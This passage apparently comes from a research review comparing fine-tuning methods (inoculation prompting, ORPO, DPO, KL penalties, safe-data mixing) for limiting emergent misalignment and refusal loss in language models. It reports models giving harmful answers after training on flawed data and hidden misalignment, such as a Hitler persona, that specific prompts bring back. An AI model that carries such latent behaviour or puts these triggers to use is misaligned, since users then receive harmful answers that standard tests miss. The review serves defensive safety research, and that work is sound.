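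With up to 50,000 training tokens, the methods had similar attack success rates, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Differences between the methods became apparent at 200,000 tokens and above. At 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7 per cent and an accuracy of 60.0 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent and 73.5 per cent for inoculation prompting. ORPO's accuracy was therefore 13.5 points lower, while its 0.6-point safety advantage was too small to distinguish from chance in this study. Vennemeyer and colleagues accordingly recommend inoculation prompting as a default and see ORPO as an option for long training runs. When the researchers repeated the comparison across models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, the same two methods had the best trade-offs at 400,000 tokens.

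The averages over all training lengths and attacks support these conclusions less strongly. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Method | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
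| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

On engineering, law and cybersecurity, all the intervals overlap, and on law the best and worst methods differ by only half a point. The methods differ clearly only on GSM8K, where the KL penalty did worst and its interval lies entirely above that of plain SFT. Yet the abstract lists KL regularisation among the methods that substantially reduce vulnerability. Averaging over training lengths can hide a difference that appears late in training, but Vennemeyer and colleagues also say that the methods were similar in short runs, so KL's high average probably comes from the longer runs.

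Inoculation prompting also averaged 1.6 points more than SFT on GSM8K, although the text describes it as consistently equal or better. ORPO's attack success rate at 800,000 tokens was above its average of 6.8 per cent, so it probably rose late in training too.

### Unequal data and unclear losses

Both the training objective and the data varied between runs in Vennemeyer and colleagues' comparison, although they describe the objective as the only difference. DPO and ORPO need rejected responses, and the researchers included unsafe ones. The SFT and KL runs had no such examples. ORPO's advantage over SFT on GSM8K may therefore come from the extra safety data.

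Comparing ORPO with DPO is fairer because both used chosen and rejected responses. On GSM8K, ORPO's rate averaged 2.3 points lower than DPO's, which fits the earlier evidence for keeping some cross-entropy alongside a preference loss. On the other datasets, the two differed by at most 0.6 points, and DPO had the lower rate on engineering.

The fixed token budget may also have affected the results. If the budget counts the tokens of rejected responses, an ORPO run contains perhaps half as many worked solutions as an SFT run with the same budget. Less training on the task would explain both ORPO's lower accuracy and its lower attack success, since attack success tended to rise with training. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest instead that ORPO's combined loss is harder to optimise. This explanation is less convincing because the preference term has a coefficient of only 0.05, so the gradient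 should be close to SFT's.

The paper also gives several losses in non-standard forms. Its ORPO term compares total log-probabilities, with no odds ratio and no averaging over tokens, which makes it the same as CPO's preference term with a β of 1. Once the chosen response's total log-probability is 5 higher than the rejected one's, this term pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 0.0003, compared with 1 for cross-entropy. DPO appears without its reference model, and the KL penalty has a minus sign, which would reward drift. These may be mistakes only in the write-up, but if the code matches the formulas, the results are for different methods from the ones named in the table.

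Vennemeyer and colleagues also used an unusual form of inoculation prompting, inserting requests for bad behaviour, such as a logical fallacy, into half of the training prompts. Their data are harmless, and the method as they describe it changes only the prompts. The model would then learn to answer correctly even when asked for a bad answer, whereas ordinary inoculation prompting teaches it to follow such requests. Learning to ignore bad instructions could itself make a model harder to attack.

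### Persona drift

Attack success measures whether a model can resist attempts to misuse it. Persona drift is a change in the character the model shows when nobody is attacking it. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured this drift using statements from earlier research at Anthropic that express Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy. The score is the probability that the model answers as a person with that trait would.

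Scores changed little in short runs but rose in runs of 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. SFT did worst on GSM8K, with the largest rise, and inoculation prompting did almost as badly. ORPO and the KL penalty caused no statistically significant change at any length. All the methods caused less drift on the legal data. Results on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable, so behaviour did not decline in general.

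Training on correct mathematics solutions surprisingly raises a model's Machiavellianism score, and a loss of confidence could explain part of the increase. An aligned assistant normally gives trait-matching answers a low probability. If training on mathematics makes it less sure how to respond to statements about itself, that probability moves up towards one half, and the score rises even if the model has not become more manipulative in conversation. Free-form answers would help to distinguish a loss of confidence from a real increase in manipulativeness.

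Inoculation prompting's failure here is easier to understand. The persona statements contain no instruction to misbehave, so training with such instructions helps little. GSM8K solutions also contain no bad behaviour to attribute to an inoculation prompt.

### Training on subtly harmful data

Emergent misalignment is a more serious kind of drift. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Kaczér and colleagues wanted to prevent harmful behavior from spreading in this way while still letting the model learn whatever was in the training data. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service face this problem because they cannot read every customer's dataset.

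The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32B version, fine-tuned on four datasets of flawed code or bad legal, medical and security advice. Each dataset had 5,400 training examples, with errors subtle enough to pass a casual reading. The fine-tuned models then answered 8 general questions in 3 formats each, and GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so nonsense did not count.

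Several of their defences, described in earlier sections, add something to the loss or the activations. The simplest of the others mixes safe examples into the training data. These were harmless requests with good answers from WildGuardMix, a public dataset, and amounted to 5 per cent of the training data.

They also developed a way to select the safe examples. For each candidate answer, let a be its average cross-entropy under an aligned model and m its average under several deliberately misaligned ones. The score is

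(m − a) / (a + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops very low values of a from dominating. If a is 1.0 and m is 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A high score marks an answer that misalignment makes less likely, and training on it should therefore oppose misalignment. The misaligned models had trained only on the other domains, so the selection used no knowledge of the dataset under test. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so the researchers filtered out answers that opened with words such as "sorry".

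The table shows the results, in per cent, of training on bad legal advice. The narrow column is the share of misaligned answers to held-out legal questions. The row for the model's own answers uses the same kind of harmless prompts, with answers from the original model.

| Method | 7B: misaligned | 7B: incoherent | 7B: narrow | 32B: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 25.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 40.8 |
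| KL penalty | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| LDIFS | 26.8 | 19.9 | 22.0 | Not reported |
| Preventive steering | 1.0 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5 | 13.6 | 18.1 | 4.5 |
| Random safe examples | 2.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Selected safe examples | 0.8 | 15.0 | 21.7 | 4.0 |
| The model's own answers | 2.5 | 14.5 | 23.4 | 3.8 |

The KL penalty, preventive steering and safe examples all removed most of the misalignment. LDIFS, which penalises changes in internal activations, had no useful effect. Results were similar on the other three datasets, except that plain SFT on flawed code caused much less misalignment (4.0 per cent for the 7B model).

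Kaczér and colleagues count it as a success when the model still learns the narrow bad behaviour, because this shows that the defence does not block learning. By that standard, mixing in selected examples is the best method in the table. A developer whose dataset contains bad advice by accident would not want the model to learn it. Preventive steering is better for that developer, since it reduced bad legal advice from 22.7 to 3.9 per cent and also stopped the bad behaviour from spreading.

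The advantage of selecting examples nearly disappeared at 32 billion parameters. Averaged over the four datasets, the 32B model's misalignment was 5.2 per cent with random safe examples and 4.5 per cent with selected ones, compared with 2.2 and 1.0 per cent for the 7B model. When the added data rose from 5 to 50 per cent, selected examples reduced the 32B model's average to 0.3 per cent. Inoculation prompting worked better on the larger model, reducing average misalignment by 85 per cent at 32B and 39 per cent at 7B, perhaps because the larger model follows the evil instruction more fully and so has less to learn from the data.

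Most of these numbers come from one training run each. The same KL setting on the legal data gave 2.2 per cent in the main comparison and 3.0 per cent in a separate table, so differences of about one percentage point between methods mean little. The 32B percentages for plain SFT and the KL penalty are consistent with only 240 answers per model, which would give KL's 5.8 per cent a standard error of about 1.5 points. The large differences, such as the one between LDIFS and the KL penalty, are far too big to be noise.

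### Learning harmless tasks

A defence against misalignment is of little use if it works by preventing learning, so Kaczér and colleagues tested the 7B model on the swapped-symbol algebra described earlier. A KL penalty reduced accuracy from at least 30 per cent to no more than 1 per cent. With inoculation prompting, preventive steering or the safe examples, the model could still learn the new symbols.

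The KL penalty helped when the algebra symbols kept their usual meanings. Plain SFT lowered accuracy from 40.8 to 37.0 per cent, while SFT with the penalty raised it to 48.2. On questions in Faroese, the model scored 0 before fine-tuning, 41.6 after plain SFT and 44.6 after SFT with the KL penalty. Preventive steering averaged 48.9 over five runs, compared with 40.7 for plain SFT, though the researchers could not fully explain why. A KL penalty is therefore a problem mainly for tasks that contradict what the reference model would do, such as redefining addition, and few ordinary fine-tuning tasks do that.

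The loss of capability was less extreme in their reinforcement learning experiment on GSM8K. KL coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 reduced final accuracy from 91 per cent to 88, 78 and 61 per cent respectively, while inoculation prompting left it at 91 per cent.

### Why the studies differ on KL

In both studies, a KL penalty kept the model's character stable when nobody was attacking it. Vennemeyer and colleagues also report that the penalty slowed the rise in the success rate of attacks on the model's refusals. Their averages support this only weakly, since the rate with the penalty was higher than with plain SFT on GSM8K and lower by less than the margin of error on the other datasets. A penalty computed on mathematics solutions protects refusals only indirectly. Kaczér and colleagues did not test refusals under attack, so part of the apparent disagreement comes from the studies measuring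 different things.

The coefficients are harder to reconcile, since Vennemeyer and colleagues used 0.001 and Kaczér and colleagues used 0.1. The second group also tried other values on the 7B model, with the following results in per cent.

| KL coefficient | Legal: misaligned | Legal: narrow | Code: misaligned | Code: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 4.0 | 51.6 |
| 0.01 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 1.1 | 52.5 |
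| 0.03 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 0.5 | 50.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 0.4 | 25.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 |

At a coefficient of 0.01, the KL penalty hardly affected misalignment from the legal data. Vennemeyer and colleagues used 0.001, so if the units were the same, their training should have been very close to plain SFT. The fixed-point formula for a KL penalty implies the same, since a coefficient of 0.001 still lets every demonstrated token reach a probability of at least 0.999. Yet on GSM8K, their KL runs had less persona drift and a higher average attack success rate than SFT.

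The study's code may have summed the KL penalty over tokens but averaged the cross-entropy, which would make the effective coefficient 0.2 for a 200-token solution. Otherwise, the differences from SFT may be mostly chance, at least for persona drift, where the paper reports whether each method differs from the original model but not from the other methods. Either way, the study is weak evidence about how a properly tuned KL penalty affects refusals.

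The sweep also shows how much the best coefficient depends on the training data. With flawed code, a coefficient of 0.03 removed 87 per cent of the general misalignment and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. With bad legal advice, no coefficient achieved both. Legal advice resembles the general test questions more than code does, so a penalty strong enough to stop the misalignment from spreading also stops the model from learning to give the bad advice.

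A better choice of prompts may avoid this problem. Training on the model's own answers to added prompts, which the table of legal results includes, acts as a KL penalty on those prompts. It reduced misalignment about as much as the explicit KL penalty, and the model still learned the narrow task in full. The explicit penalty instead applied to the legal training examples, where it directly opposed the task. On the 32B model, 1.7 per cent of answers were incoherent with this method, compared with 7.6 per cent with random safe examples, most of which other models had written.

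Protection from a KL penalty can also be temporary. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026), cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that KL regularisation suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment returns after very little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller weight change than becoming harmful in one domain, and that the general solution is more stable. The penalty holds the model at the narrow solution, and training moves to the general one once the penalty is gone. This is a reason for caution about decaying penalties, such as the one in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, when the training data are harmful.

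### Preference training on safety data

Preference methods rank differently when the training data are meant to teach safety. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared DPO, ORPO, KTO and the reinforcement learning method PPO in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, an EACL student workshop paper. They took LLaMA-7B after SFT on ordinary instructions and trained it with each method on a mixture of about 9,700 ordinary examples and 10,800 safety examples that each paired a safe response with an unsafe one.

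The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered at a low sampling temperature. The safety training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the other two test sets were not used in training.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
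| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

ORPO did worst of the four on every test set and was weakest on unfamiliar requests. All the models refused fewer than 3 per cent of harmless requests, so DPO's safety did not come from refusing everything. DPO's main drawback was that its answers to ordinary questions were much less concise.

The SFT row is a poor baseline because that model was not trained on safety data. Comparing the other four is more informative, although LLaMA-7B dates from early 2023 and the paper describes tuning only for PPO. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO's supervised term limits its performance. This agrees with Gorbatovski and colleagues, who found that ORPO's preference term did much better as a second stage when they dropped the cross-entropy.

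Vennemeyer and colleagues found ORPO to be the safest method on GSM8K and saw little benefit from DPO. This reverses the LLaMA-7B result, but both can be right. LLaMA-7B refused few harmful requests to begin with, so DPO could make it safer by changing its behaviour more than ORPO did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already refused most harmful requests, so a method that changed it less would look safer. ORPO's supervised term would then hinder a developer who wants to teach refusals but help one who wants to keep them. Neither study tests this explanation, and differences in tuning could also account for the reversal.

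### Larger models

The largest models in the controlled comparisons have 32 billion parameters. Studies of larger models have mostly varied the data, the prompts or the length of training rather than the loss. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on flawed code. To isolate the effect of the flaws, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code.

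GPT-4o became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs, while three others did so in one of the two. Misalignment was scarce in the smaller models, whereas Kaczér and colleagues found rates of 25 to 41 per cent after training on legal advice. The kind of data explains much of this difference, because they found a rate of only about 4 per cent at both sizes after training on code.

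Misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned the task. Stopping early avoided it while keeping an average of 93 per cent of task performance. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the last step without detectable misalignment was step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93 per cent of the task. Each stopping point was the last version with no statistically significant harm, so small effects may remain. The researchers had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they reduced the learning rate to 3 per cent of its usual value instead. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of task performance.

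Early stopping is an important baseline because it needs no reference model or coefficient, and because Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the methods differed little in short runs. Kaczér and colleagues trained every model for a full epoch, so a shorter run might have avoided some of the misalignment their defences prevented.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

A model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave on prompts that resemble its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed this for several of the defences above, in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

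One study fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of flawed code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the same eight general questions as earlier studies. When flawed code made up 90 per cent of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When a system prompt told it to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0 per cent. With the same prompt and only 20 per cent flawed code in training, the rate was still 22.3 per cent. In another experiment, the training data were recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

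This is a serious problem for the method that Kaczér and colleagues recommend. They added an even smaller amount of safe data, and their test of general misalignment used the same eight questions. Their narrow-domain results already show that the bad behaviour survives on legal questions. The most important test is whether a legal-sounding prompt would also bring out harmful answers on other subjects. The KL penalty and preventive steering left less bad behaviour in the narrow domain, so there may be less for such a prompt to trigger, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test either method.

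Inoculation prompting has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When prompted with the answer format from those 90 examples, the model said its name was Hitler 31 per cent of the time. When training included an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character, the rate fell to 1 per cent or less in most runs. Restoring that prompt after training raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in many cases.

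The effect was weaker when the model had written its own training answers under the inoculation prompt. Under the original prompt, GPT-4.1 trained to tell obvious lies gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6 per cent if another model had. Prompts similar or opposite to the original no longer triggered any misalignment in GPT-4.1, but Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way.

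*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to look for such triggers. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced internal activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than the prompts' wording did. A developer could use the similarity to rank candidate test prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to an earlier stage, before post-training. After later training on risky advice, one model inoculated this way gave misaligned answers to 17 per cent of questions outside that domain, compared with 41 per cent without inoculation. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well outside the domain and better within it.

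### Repair after training

Developers can also try to undo the damage with further SFT on good examples. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made models of 7 to 14 billion parameters misaligned by training them on one task in one field, such as tutoring in medicine. Further training on good answers from almost any other task or field reduced misalignment nearly to zero. The misalignment had spread more readily to the same task in other fields than to other tasks in the same field, so a safety test should include the kind of task in the training data.

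Dubiński and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on flawed code and then training it on 10,000 good examples removed nearly all the misalignment the code had caused. With the Python prompt, 0.41 per cent of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. When good and bad data were mixed in a single run, 22 to 25 per cent remained. This suggests that the order of training matters, although the amounts of data also differed.

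Differences in response length may explain some apparent repairs of misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once. The speed depended largely on differences in length between the good and bad responses. When the lengths were equalised and the meaning preserved, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.
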